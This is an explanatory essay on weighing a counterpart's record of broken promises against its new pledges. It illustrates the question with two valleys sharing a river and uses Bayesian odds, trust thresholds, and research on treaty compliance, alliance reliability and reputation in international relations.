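# Weighing a Counterpart's Past Record Against Its New Commitments

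## What is being judged, and how sure one has to be

People, companies and governments often have to decide whether to rely on a promise from a party that broke an earlier one. A bank does this when a borrower who once defaulted asks for another loan, and a government does so when a rival that violated one treaty proposes another. How much the broken promise should count depends on why the party broke it, and how sure one has to be before relying on the new one depends on what one stands to gain and lose.

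Suppose two farming valleys share a river, and the upper valley's water board runs a dam. Three years ago the board agreed to release a fixed amount of water to the lower valley each summer. In return, the lower valley's farmers' cooperative agreed to pay a share of the dam's upkeep each spring. The board released the water for two summers. In the third, which was dry, it took the cooperative's money but kept the water, and the cooperative lost part of its harvest. The board now offers a new agreement on the same terms for the coming year. If the cooperative relies on it, its members will plant rice, which earns more than barley but fails without river water. Otherwise they will plant barley, which can grow on rain alone.

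The cooperative is the *assessor*, the party that must decide whether to rely on a promise. In other cases the assessor is a single person, a state, a regulator or a public. The board is the *counterpart*, the party that makes the promise and whose interests partly oppose the assessor's, since both valleys want the same water. The counterpart's *record* is all its past commitments, kept and broken, with the circumstances of each, so it includes the two good summers as well as the bad one. The *pledge* is the new commitment on offer. A *breach* is a failure to do what a commitment in force required. If the board had openly withdrawn from the old agreement or rewritten it before the summer, that would have been a *revision*. A revision may hurt the cooperative just as badly, but it leaves no commitment in force for the board to violate.

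### The commitment problem

The board may well have meant what it promised. In spring it wants the cooperative's money and intends to release the water. By August it has the money, its own fields are dry, and every litre it sends downstream is one it can't use on them. A counterpart's *temptation* is what it would gain at a given moment by breaking its commitment. It can be almost nothing on the day of signing and large on the day of performance. The commitment problem is that a promise can be sincere when made but against the promiser's interest when it falls due.

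The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, held that a promise is necessary whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat, and that a convincing one can be very hard to make. His example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, and both would be better off if the oath were binding, but the kidnapper knows that the prisoner, once free, will have every reason to go to the police. They may find no way to bind the prisoner. He could give the kidnapper a hold over him by confessing to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, by doing such a thing in front of the kidnapper. For the same reason, Schelling counted liability to lawsuits among a corporation's privileges, since nobody would have lent the corporation money without it.

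Two decades later, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) generalised the problem. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, the policymaker picks the best action given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. They show that such a policy is generally worse than one the policymaker could have bound itself to. Suppose a government would rather have no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will build no flood defences there. Once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better course. People foresee this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up dams and levees. Patents raise the same difficulty. The prospect of a monopoly draws money into invention, but once the invention exists, the public would do best if the government cancelled the monopoly.

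A model with two periods is enough to show the mechanism. What people do in the first period depends on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period they have already chosen, so a government that simply does what is best from then on has no reason to count the effect of its policy on that choice. Kydland and Prescott isolate this missing effect mathematically. The consistent policy, which ignores it, is the best one only if early behaviour does not respond to later policy, or if the response makes no difference to the outcome.

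Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, because the policymaker in their model takes the whole future into account. Bad faith is not the cause either. The economist Nancy Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found the result surprising because it requires neither a greedy government nor citizens with conflicting goals. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the economics Nobel Prize (2004) named this problem of time consistency as the key insight of their 1977 article. So even if the cooperative found that the board was entirely sincere in April, it would still not know what the board will do in a dry August.

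### Relying and trusting

The cooperative can plant rice without liking the board or thinking well of it. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. One can rely on a person's habits, fear or other motives compatible with ill will. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on the other's goodwill, and she defines it, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". After a poisoning scare, shoppers with nowhere else to go may keep buying from the local shop, relying on the security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They may also trust him not to want his customers harmed. Kant's neighbours, who set their routines by his, might have been disappointed but not betrayed if he had overslept.

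Baier also proposes treating trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. This helps with a mixed record. The cooperative might reasonably trust the board with the dam's accounts but not with the water in a drought.

Goodwill is hard to define when the counterpart is an organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in groups or governments only where it shares important features with trust between persons. A board with changing members has no single set of motives to assess. The cooperative needs to know only whether it can rely on getting the water next summer.

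The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, bases even trust on something an assessor can examine from outside, which he calls *encapsulated interest*. On his account, I trust you when we have an ongoing relationship in which each does things for the other, and I am quite sure that you value it enough to want it to continue. You then have your own reason to look after my interests. Schelling had made much the same point about agreements that no court enforces. The prospect of future agreements sustains them, so long as those future agreements are worth more than the momentary gain from cheating.

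Hardin acknowledges that this condition can fail, because someone with a strong interest in keeping an agreement may still break it. He argues that even people who deal with each other all the time cannot rely on their relationship when very large sums are at stake. Hardly anyone, for example, would sell a house in return for twenty years of monthly payments under a contract that no court would enforce. For the cooperative, a record of good dealings in spring, however long, may therefore matter less than how valuable water becomes in August.

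Hardin concedes that other grounds for trust are credible, such as a person's moral commitment to keeping agreements or a settled character as a reliable partner, though he thinks them much rarer than encapsulated interest. If trustworthiness is a matter of character, and one assessor trusts a counterpart while another distrusts it, one of them is mistaken, but both can be right if trustworthiness rests on the counterpart's relationship with each of them. Suppose the board once cheated a third valley with which it had few dealings. If character is what matters, this is a reason for the cooperative to distrust the board, but on Hardin's view it may mean little, provided the board has much more to lose by cheating the cooperative.

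### What a breach may show

In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier observed that trust includes a belief in the other's competence as well as their goodwill. Together with Hardin's point about interests, this gives an assessor at least three explanations for any breach.

One explanation is the counterpart's *type*, a lasting trait that the assessor cannot observe directly. The board may be an *opportunist*, a type that keeps its word only when it benefits. Another explanation is the counterpart's interests at the time. The drought may have made water so valuable that even a board with some attachment to its promises broke them. The last explanation is the counterpart's ability to keep its word. The sluice gate may have jammed, or the reservoir may have held too little water to release.

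The cooperative lost the same crops in each case, but it should expect different things next summer. An opportunistic board will withhold water again whenever it benefits from doing so, so the cooperative has to estimate how often that will be. If the board withheld water only because of the drought, the risk is higher when the forecast is dry. If the gate jammed, the cooperative needs to know whether the board has repaired it. Researchers disagree about how much, if at all, past conduct helps predict future conduct once one knows a party's present interests.

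The explanations also overlap. A board that never pays for maintenance will eventually be unable to release water, and the cooperative may fairly attribute that inability to type or to interest. Sometimes it is unclear whether a breach even took place. Schelling pointed out that an observable outcome often has several causes, only one of which the agreement covers. If a country agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible", a bad year for exports does not prove that it failed to try. Likewise, the cooperative sees the river's level, which depends on rainfall and on other users upstream as well as on the board's gate.

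### Evidence as odds

The cooperative needs to estimate the probability that the board will keep this particular pledge. Economists tend to understand trust itself this way. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes their concept as purely calculative, meaning that people form subjective probabilities about what others will do. Many philosophers would say this leaves out what is distinctive about trust, but it works well as an account of reliance and comes with a rule for learning from evidence.

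The rule is Bayes' rule, and its most convenient form uses odds. The odds that the board will keep its word are the probability that it will, divided by the probability that it will not, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Write K for "the board would keep the pledge", B for "the board would break it", and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule in its usual form gives

P(K given E) = P(E given K) × P(K) / P(E)

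and the same expression holds for B, with B in place of K. Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves

P(K given E) / P(B given E) = [P(K) / P(B)] × [P(E given K) / P(E given B)].

The left side is the odds after the evidence. The right side is the odds before the evidence, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the counterpart would keep the pledge, divided by its probability if the counterpart would break it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

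Suppose the cooperative starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the board will keep its new pledge, and then considers the dry summer. It estimates that a board that would break the pledge had a 60 percent chance of withholding water in such a summer, and that a board that would keep it had a 30 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 2, a probability of one third. Now suppose an engineer reports that the gate had jammed because of an unforeseeable fault. Such a fault is equally probable under either kind of board, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.

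This calculation does not include the size of the damage. Even if a breach ruined the cooperative, the cooperative learns little from it about the future if nearly any board would have done the same in that drought. It can learn a good deal from a trivial breach that only an opportunist would have bothered to commit. Damage matters a great deal to the decision, but at a different step.

### The trust threshold

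That point is the comparison of stakes. Let G be what the assessor gains by relying on the pledge if the counterpart keeps it, and L what the assessor loses by relying on it if the counterpart breaks it. Both are measured against what the assessor would have had without relying at all, which counts as zero. If p is the probability that the counterpart will keep the pledge, relying on it is worth, on average,

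p × G − (1 − p) × L.

This is greater than zero exactly when p is greater than L/(G + L). That fraction is the *trust threshold*, the probability of compliance above which relying is worth the risk. Equivalently, the odds of compliance must exceed L/G.

If the cooperative plants rice and gets river water, it earns 1 unit more than it would from barley, after paying the board. If the water doesn't come, it ends up 4 units worse off than with barley, because it loses the crop, the seed and the payment. So G = 1 and L = 4, and the threshold is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. At a probability of 0.9, relying on the board gains the cooperative 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 units on average. At 0.6, it loses 1 unit on average, even though the board is still more likely than not to keep its word. A cooperative at odds of 1 to 2 after the dry summer needs further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of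 8 to reach 4 to 1. That evidence could come from the good summers, from the new pledge itself, or from a *costly signal*, an act that a party intending to break its word would lose too much by copying.

The threshold depends on the stakes: with L at 1 instead of 4 it would be 0.5, and with L at 99 it would be 0.99. Two sensible assessors can therefore agree about a counterpart's honesty and still make opposite decisions. G and L should measure what the outcomes are worth to the assessor, which need not be their value in money. L is larger than the market value of the rice if a failed harvest would bankrupt half the members, and G is larger than one season's extra income if a successful year would make a lasting settlement over the river possible.

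In the sociologist James Coleman's 1990 model, the decision to trust depends on expected gain (G) and expected loss (L), so an assessor should be wary of letting the counterpart supply either estimate. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes influence these expectations. They present the drawback of drawing in friends and family as a benefit. The recruit may then reason correctly from values of G and L that the recruiter chose.

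### Two ways to be wrong

The cooperative can make two mistakes. It can rely on a board that will break its word, or refuse a board that would have kept it.

| | The board would keep the pledge | The board would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The cooperative relies and plants rice | gains 1 | loses 4 |
| The cooperative refuses and plants barley | 0, and misses a gain of 1 | 0, and avoids a loss of 4 |

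Relying on a pledge that is then broken means a loss of 4, and refusing one that would have been kept means a loss of 1, so one harvest lost to a broken pledge cancels the gains from four kept ones. If the board has a 0.7 probability of keeping its pledge, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from relying and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from refusing, so the cooperative does better to refuse. Yet in seven out of ten such situations, it will turn away a board that would have released the water. With stakes this uneven, a sound decision is unjust to the counterpart more often than not, and a reformed counterpart has some reason to complain.

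Mistaken trust is also easier to see than mistaken refusal. If the cooperative plants rice and the water fails to come, everybody in the valley knows. If it turns the agreement down and plants barley, nobody finds out what the board would have done, and the missed unit of income appears in no one's accounts. An assessor who learns only from visible mistakes will tend over time to refuse too much.

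Experiments suggest that people do not naturally decide by the threshold, though they depart from it the other way. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) compared choices in a lottery with choices in a trust game, in which another person decides whether the player's money comes back. When the chance of getting the money back was 46 percent, participants were significantly more willing to take the risk with a person than with the lottery. Changing the probability also affected their lottery choices more than their trust choices. The formula L/(G + L) is therefore a standard for deciding well but a poor predictor of what an unaided assessor will do.

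## Counting past breaches and reading what they show

Everyone in the lower valley remembers what the board did in the dry summer. Kept promises attract no notice, so an assessor who works from memory will recall most of the breaches and few of the successes. Before turning the record into a probability, the cooperative should list every comparable commitment the board has made, including the ones it kept. It should then sort the failures by kind, ask what the board stood to gain from each, and allow for breaches the cooperative never discovered.

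### Listing the kept promises too

Legal scholars often repeat that nearly all states keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) knew of nobody who had supplied evidence for this and doubted that anyone could. They saw no obvious way to count Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan. They concluded that nobody can measure the general level of compliance with treaties. An assessor has a narrower question and can choose past commitments that resemble the new one. For example, a small, oil-rich neighbour assessing a promise from Iraq would learn more from Kuwait's experience than from Turkey's.

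The count also depends on what the counterpart promised. Earlier research on military alliances had suggested that states join their allies' wars only about 25 percent of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues objected that many treaties specify when the promise applies, so a state that stays out of a war its treaty does not cover has not broken its promise. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds reported that states fulfil about 75 percent of their alliance commitments, which suggests that much of the apparent unreliability came from counting wars the treaties did not cover.

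Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019), report 71 violations among 272 alliances between 1919 and 1989, or 26 percent. Their rate has a different denominator from Leeds's similar figure, because it includes alliances that no war ever called on. Narang and LeVeck acknowledge the difficulty. They measure a state's unreliability by the number of alliances it has violated, so a state that never had to choose gets the same clean score as one that fought when its ally needed it. An assessor should list the occasions on which the counterpart had to perform, as well as the agreements it signed.

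Suppose the cooperative looks back twelve years and finds thirteen promises about the river that fell due. They include the three summer releases, some smaller releases in spring and autumn, and a few promises to warn the lower valley before opening the floodgates. For now, it gives each promise equal weight, regardless of age.

### Sorting the failures

In six of the thirteen cases, the board did not do what the cooperative expected, but "broken promise" is too broad a label for all six.

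| Kind of failure | On the river | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | The board takes the payment and keeps the gate shut | Count it against the board |
| Open revision | In March, before anyone has planted, the board withdraws its offer of a spring release | Leave it out, unless the new agreement would let the board withdraw after planting |
| Missed deadline | The water arrives two weeks late | Find out why, and whether the delay did harm |
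| Disputed wording | The board sends the agreed volume in one week, and the farmers had expected it over two months | Leave it out, and write the next clause more clearly |
| Inability | A landslide blocks the channel | Leave it out if the cause was outside the board's control and is unlikely to recur |

The cooperative leaves out the revision, the disputed wording and the landslide, so ten cases remain. It counts the late release as a breach because the board was filling its own ponds during those two weeks and seedlings died. The dry summer and an autumn in which the board drew more than its agreed share bring the total to three breaches. The board kept its word in the other seven cases.

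Some of these choices depend on what the assessor wants to predict. Narang and LeVeck used data in which a state that unilaterally ends an alliance counts as a violator, even if it broke no specific term. Another dataset includes only failures to fight when the treaty required it. Narang and LeVeck preferred the broader rule because a state that walks out of one alliance may walk out of the next, which would leave its new partner as alone as a breach would. The cooperative can leave the March withdrawal out of its count because the farmers still had time to plant something else. If the new agreement allowed the board to withdraw in June, with rice already in the fields, the March withdrawal would count as a failure.

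The labels need evidence, since people readily blame other people's failures on bad character. For the late release, the cooperative has the level of the board's ponds as evidence. If it had only its anger to go on, the honest entry would be "missed deadline, cause unknown".

### Honest failures and easy promises

Chayes and Chayes expect most failures to fall in the more innocent rows of the table. In their view, states usually fail to comply because a treaty is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or social or economic conditions have changed in ways they can't control. They consider deliberate violation for gain less common. They presume that states tend to comply, partly because officials can't reweigh the pros and cons of every obligation and so follow the rule until something forces them to reconsider. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they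 feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes do allow for deliberate violation, especially when the circumstances behind the original bargain have changed a great deal.

If they are right, an assessor should treat most failures as problems to solve with the counterpart, through clearer wording or technical help, and should hesitate to infer bad faith from a single failure.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties with little enforcement, but they object to what others infer from this. States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to violate constantly. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties require little.

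In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, and her count doesn't adjust for how hard the music was.

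What Downs and colleagues call *depth of cooperation* is how much change a treaty demands in states' behaviour, compared with how they would act if there were no treaty. In their model, two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to reduce it. As the agreed cut grows, the benefit of the treaty rises, but the gain from cheating rises faster. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A country's perfect record on 5 percent cuts is therefore very weak evidence of how it would behave under a 30 percent cut.

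Downs and colleagues find that many real agreements required little change from states. The interim agreement from the first round of Soviet–American strategic arms talks froze each side's land-based intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the number it already had or was building. The treaty from the second round allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it. One counterexample is the later treaty that cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge it but suspect it was less demanding than it looks, because the Soviet system that had built the warheads was disappearing.

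They also looked for deliberate violations and found many under a demanding agreement, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Some of the treaty's terms were ambiguous, such as "naval base" and "fortification", which it never defined, but neither ambiguity nor lack of capacity explains why the ships were larger than announced.

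Neither side can say what share of all failures is deliberate. Chayes and Chayes hold that nobody can measure compliance in general. Downs and colleagues chose prominent exceptions, which prove that deliberate cheating occurs but don't show how often. Downs and colleagues also concede that their argument would fail if important treaties seldom gave states much reason to cheat. An assessor judging a single counterpart doesn't need the overall share, because it can examine each failure individually. The point about depth still matters, because it applies to any record of kept promises.

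### Weighting by temptation

Three of the seven promises that the board kept required almost no sacrifice. Two were promises to warn people before it opened the floodgates. The third was the release in the first of the two good summers, which was so wet that the reservoir overflowed.

The likelihood ratio measures how little such cases prove. Suppose a board that would keep the new pledge gives a flood warning 99 percent of the time, and a board that would break it does so 97 percent of the time. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.97, or 1.02, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. Suppose also that in the second good summer, which was fairly dry, the first kind of board would have released the water with a probability of 0.9 and the second with a probability of 0.45. That release has a ratio of 2, so it moves the odds as far as 34 flood warnings would.

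A breach works the other way round. Failing to give a warning that required no sacrifice has a ratio of 0.01/0.03, or one third, which is worse for the board than the one half the cooperative assigned to the dry summer. The board may have been careless rather than opportunistic, but a careless board is also a risk to someone planting rice.

The weights also need updating as circumstances change. Leeds argues that leaders rarely make alliances that they already expect to violate, so violations should follow changes in a state's situation. She found that shifts in a state's power since it signed, or in its domestic political institutions, were strong predictors of violation. Major powers and non-democracies, which on her account face milder consequences for breaking their word, also violated more often. The cooperative therefore needs to ask what has changed upstream since each promise. If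 the upper valley has doubled its irrigated land, a release that was easy for the board ten years ago would be much harder now, and having kept the old promise is weaker evidence that it will keep the new one. If an election replaced most of the board's members, its past breaches would also be weaker evidence of what it will do now.

### Breaches in hard times

An assessor can seldom observe how tempted a counterpart was to break a commitment, but it can see what others did in the same conditions. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) applies this idea to alliances, arguing that a past violation is a useful signal only if it separates reliable partners from unreliable ones. A violation reveals little in "harder times", when many states default together, including reliable ones. It reveals more in "easier times", when mostly unreliable states default.

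In the river example, suppose most of the boards in neighbouring valleys also withheld water in the dry summer. The cooperative might then estimate that a board that would keep the new pledge had a 70 percent chance of withholding water that year, against 90 percent for one that would break it. The ratio is 0.78, so the breach only slightly lowers the odds that the board will keep the pledge. If hardly any neighbouring board had withheld water, the two figures might be 5 percent and 30 percent, and the same breach would divide those odds by six.

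LeVeck and Narang score a state's unreliability from its alliance violations, which count for less when violations were common in its region. In an appendix to *How International Reputation Matters*, Malta scores 81 for one violation in 1987, while Mali scores 6 for one in 1960. Six eastern European states that all violated alliances in 1949 score 9 each. The discount can produce odd rankings. Malta's single violation scores higher than the five listed for Russia, which total 59 by 1945, though few governments can have thought Malta the more dangerous ally.

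LeVeck and Narang then tested whether other states seem to make such allowances, using 4,794 yearly observations of whether a state gained a new alliance. States with higher unreliability scores were less likely to gain one in every version of the main analysis. A plain count of past violations predicted new alliances less well. The association was weak in the simplest version and indistinguishable from chance once the analysis allowed for the time since a state's last new alliance. They give the effect of their score as a change of about −0.01 in the log odds per point, so the 75-point difference between Malta and Mali would roughly halve a state's odds of gaining an alliance in a given year.

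The finding is less secure in a smaller sample with a control for threats from abroad, where the score's effect became indistinguishable from chance when LeVeck and Narang also allowed for the time since a state's last violation. More importantly for an assessor, they measured how prospective allies react to violations, not whether the states they forgave went on to keep their word more often. Governments may be wrong to forgive breaches in hard times. A regional count also can't distinguish a hard year from a region full of opportunists. If every board in the district cheats whenever it can, the cooperative should not be reassured that its own board did what the others did.

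### Estimating from the record

The cooperative can now turn its list into a probability. Assume that the board keeps promises of a given kind at some steady rate, which the cooperative doesn't know. If it treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before looking at the record, it has a *uniform prior*. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the rates that make the observed record more likely. After s kept promises out of n, the average of the weighted rates, which is also the probability that the board will keep the next promise, is

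(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one to the record, so a counterpart with a single kept promise doesn't score 100 percent.

With all ten promises, the estimate is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.67. But only seven of the ten involved any temptation, and the board kept four of those, which gives (4 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 5/9, or 0.56. The difference comes from the other three promises, which almost any board would have kept. Since the new pledge covers summer water, which the board will probably want for itself, 0.56 is the better estimate.

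Both estimates are below the trust threshold of 0.8. Planting rice would lose the cooperative 0.67 units on average at the higher estimate and 1.22 at the lower. The count already includes the dry summer, so also applying the earlier likelihood ratio of one half for that summer would count it twice. If the cooperative decides that the drought partly excuses the board, it can count that breach as half a case. This crude adjustment raises the estimate only to 5/8.5, or 0.59.

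The uniform prior is chosen for convenience, and a short record is compatible with many others. A prior worth *a* imaginary kept promises and *b* broken ones gives an estimate of (s + a)/(n + a + b). Suppose the cooperative knows that water boards elsewhere keep about 80 percent of such promises and gives that knowledge the weight of ten cases.

| Prior | All ten promises, seven kept | Seven tempting promises, four kept |
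|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1 kept, 1 broken) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Favourable (8 kept, 2 broken) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Unfavourable (2 kept, 8 broken) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

On the tempting promises, the estimates from the favourable and unfavourable priors differ by 0.35, because each prior counts as ten imaginary cases and the record has only seven real ones. If the board had kept forty tempting promises out of seventy, the estimates would be 0.60 and 0.53. To reach 0.8 on the actual record, the cooperative would need a prior worth twelve kept promises and one broken, and it would have to explain what that prior was based on.

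Even with the uniform prior, seven cases leave the board's true rate very uncertain. There is a 90 percent probability that it lies between 0.29 and 0.81, and only about a 6 percent probability that it exceeds 0.8. For a single decision about this year's planting, the cooperative should still use the average, 0.56, which already accounts for the chance that the true rate is higher or lower. Because the range is wide, a few more observations could shift the estimate considerably, so it may be worth paying for better information before planting.

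The cooperative has so far assumed that it noticed every breach. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman's conclusion that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, so an American count at the time would have listed many broken promises as kept. Breaches are most likely to go unnoticed where the assessor sees only an outcome with several causes, such as the river's level.

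Suppose the cooperative would notice three breaches out of four. Then each of the four tempting promises that the board seems to have kept may be a breach that escaped notice. If the board's true rate of keeping its word is p, the probability that a promise looks kept is p + (1 − p)/4, which is higher than p. Using this in Bayes' rule with the uniform prior reduces the estimate from 0.56 to 0.42. The correction is large because the board's several known breaches make it more likely that it broke other promises without being noticed.

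The cooperative could narrow the list further. If another drought is forecast, the closest precedent is the one dry summer, when the board kept the water. With zero promises kept out of one, the estimate is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.33. But the 90 percent range runs from 0.03 to 0.78, and the prior adds two imaginary cases to a single real one.

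## Does past conduct predict, or do present interests?

The board's conduct in one dry summer is weak evidence of what it will do in the next. Some political scientists would go further and advise the cooperative to ignore the board's record altogether, however long it was. They think whether the board releases water in August depends on how much it needs the water then and what it would lose by keeping it. The cooperative can look into both without using the board's record.

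Scholars of international relations have argued about this mainly in connection with threats, asking whether opponents stop believing a state that has backed down before. Governments have often assumed that they do. In their 2016 War on the Rocks article *What American Credibility Myth?*, the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo cite a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 percent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. They also cite Schelling's view that the loss of 30,000 American lives in Korea was "undoubtedly worth it" for its effect on Soviet expectations. Both arguments depend on opponents taking a state's record into account.

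### The case for power and interests

In *What causes credibility?* (2001), the political scientist Daryl Press compares two rival hypotheses about how decision makers judge an adversary's threat. Under the reputation hypothesis, they judge it by what the adversary did in the past. Under the power/interests hypothesis, they ask whether the threat serves an important interest and whether the adversary has the power to carry it out.

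To tell the two apart, Press needed a state whose record was poor but whose threats might still be frightening. He chose the Soviet Union between 1958 and 1962, when it repeatedly made threats and then backed down during three crises with the United States and its allies over Berlin and Cuba. If the reputation hypothesis were right, each unfulfilled threat should have made the next one less believable.

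Press searched American and British archives to see how officials reasoned at the time, and found that Soviet credibility grew over those years, as the power/interests hypothesis predicts. The officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, yet they did not use the Soviet Union's past behaviour to assess its threats. Press concluded that countries should not fight to build a reputation for credibility.

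Other researchers reached similar results with different observers. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) summarises the sceptics' evidence, though it disputes their conclusions. Press's later book found no sign that Nazi leaders in the 1930s predicted their opponents' actions from the times those opponents had backed down. Ted Hopf's 1994 book on American policy in the Third World reported that Soviet leaders inferred nothing from American actions in peripheral regions about how the United States would behave in Europe or East Asia. But a historical study by John Orme argued that Soviet leaders did in several cases take an American failure to respond as a lack of resolve.

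Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), gave a psychological reason why a bad record might do so little harm. People tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other party's character, and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its opponents are pleased and attribute the retreat to the situation, so they don't expect another retreat in the next crisis, when the situation will be different. When the adversary stands firm, they are displeased, attribute its firmness to character and expect more of the same. On this theory, an adversary can gain a reputation for being resolute, but not for being irresolute.

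In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a more recent sceptic, examined American threats meant to change another state's behaviour. She reports that between 1945 and 2007 the United States always followed through on such threats in crises. Yet after the Cold War the threats failed more often than not, so a good record was not enough to make them work. Saddam Hussein, for example, believed in 2003 that the United States would attack, and he resisted anyway.

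Her evidence counts against the idea that a state can get its way simply by always carrying out its threats. It is weaker evidence that observers ignore the record. Saddam evidently believed the threat, and because the record contained no unfulfilled threats, it can't show what difference one would have made.

### How the record enters through interests

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that the sceptics have set up a false choice between past conduct and present interests. Nobody can directly observe how much a state cares about an issue or how much it would mind the costs of a war, so others have to estimate both, partly from what the state did last time. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that past actions matter mainly because they inform these estimates. A state that backs down leads others to think that it cares little about what was at stake, or that it finds fighting very costly. Having drawn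 that conclusion, they may say only that the state has little interest in the matter and never mention the incident again.

The same could happen on the river. By August the farmers might talk only about how badly the board wants the water. But some of them may believe this because of what the board did in the dry summer. A historian who searched the minutes of their meetings for mentions of past breaches would find none and might wrongly conclude that the board's record had no influence.

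As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note, Press accepted that if a decision maker used an adversary's history to assess its interests or power, this would be evidence that reputation matters. But they object that in his case studies he mostly looked for leaders who justified a prediction by pointing to an earlier crisis, and paid much less attention to this indirect use of history.

They also think the sceptics looked at the wrong moment. During a crisis, leaders receive a lot of new information from negotiations and troop movements. The opponent's past record was available before the crisis and has already shaped their view of the opponent. Its influence should be easiest to see earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start a confrontation.

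Their main example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had settled colonial disputes by negotiation rather than force ever since the Suez crisis of 1956. He thought it had most recently abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. The junta did not expect Britain to respond with force. Argentine officials discussed this history before the invasion. Afterwards they often repeated that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but researchers who studied only the period from the landing onward would find no direct evidence of where that belief came from.

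### What happens to states that yield

To test their argument, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force and border violations to wars. For pairs of states in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted only disputes started against the state whose past conduct they were studying, because a state that has recently backed down may start a dispute itself to restore its image.

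They gave a state a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had used force and won. They left out outcomes that observers could read either way. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but by attacking a stronger opponent it also showed it was willing to fight. The score for bad reputation is 1 in the year after a state yields and falls by 0.1 each year, reaching zero after a decade.

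As a check, they built another score from all of a state's recent disputes, giving more weight to recent ones. The score takes the total weight of the disputes in which the state backed down, subtracts the weight of those it fought and won, and divides the result by the weight of all its disputes. Suppose a state backed down two years ago (weight 0.8) and had a stalemate six years ago (weight 0.4). Its score is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. If it had fought and won the earlier dispute, its score would be (0.8 − 0.4)/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.33. Results with this measure were much the same.

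Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also controlled for the two states' relative power, the distance between them, their alliances, how democratic they were and whether either was a major power. They controlled for the number of disputes in the previous ten years as well, because a state involved in many disputes has more chances both to yield and to face new challenges. Yielding could then appear to invite challenges when it does not.

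| Comparison | Risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the state had been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the opponent to which the state yielded | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |
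| Yielded over something else, new challenge over territory | Far smaller effect, not statistically significant |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

Yielding had a slightly larger effect than making both states in a pair fully democratic when one had been fully autocratic, but a smaller effect than many measures of power. The effect also held when the analysis compared each pair only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between pairs. But most states face no challenge from most others in a given year, so a doubled risk is usually still low.

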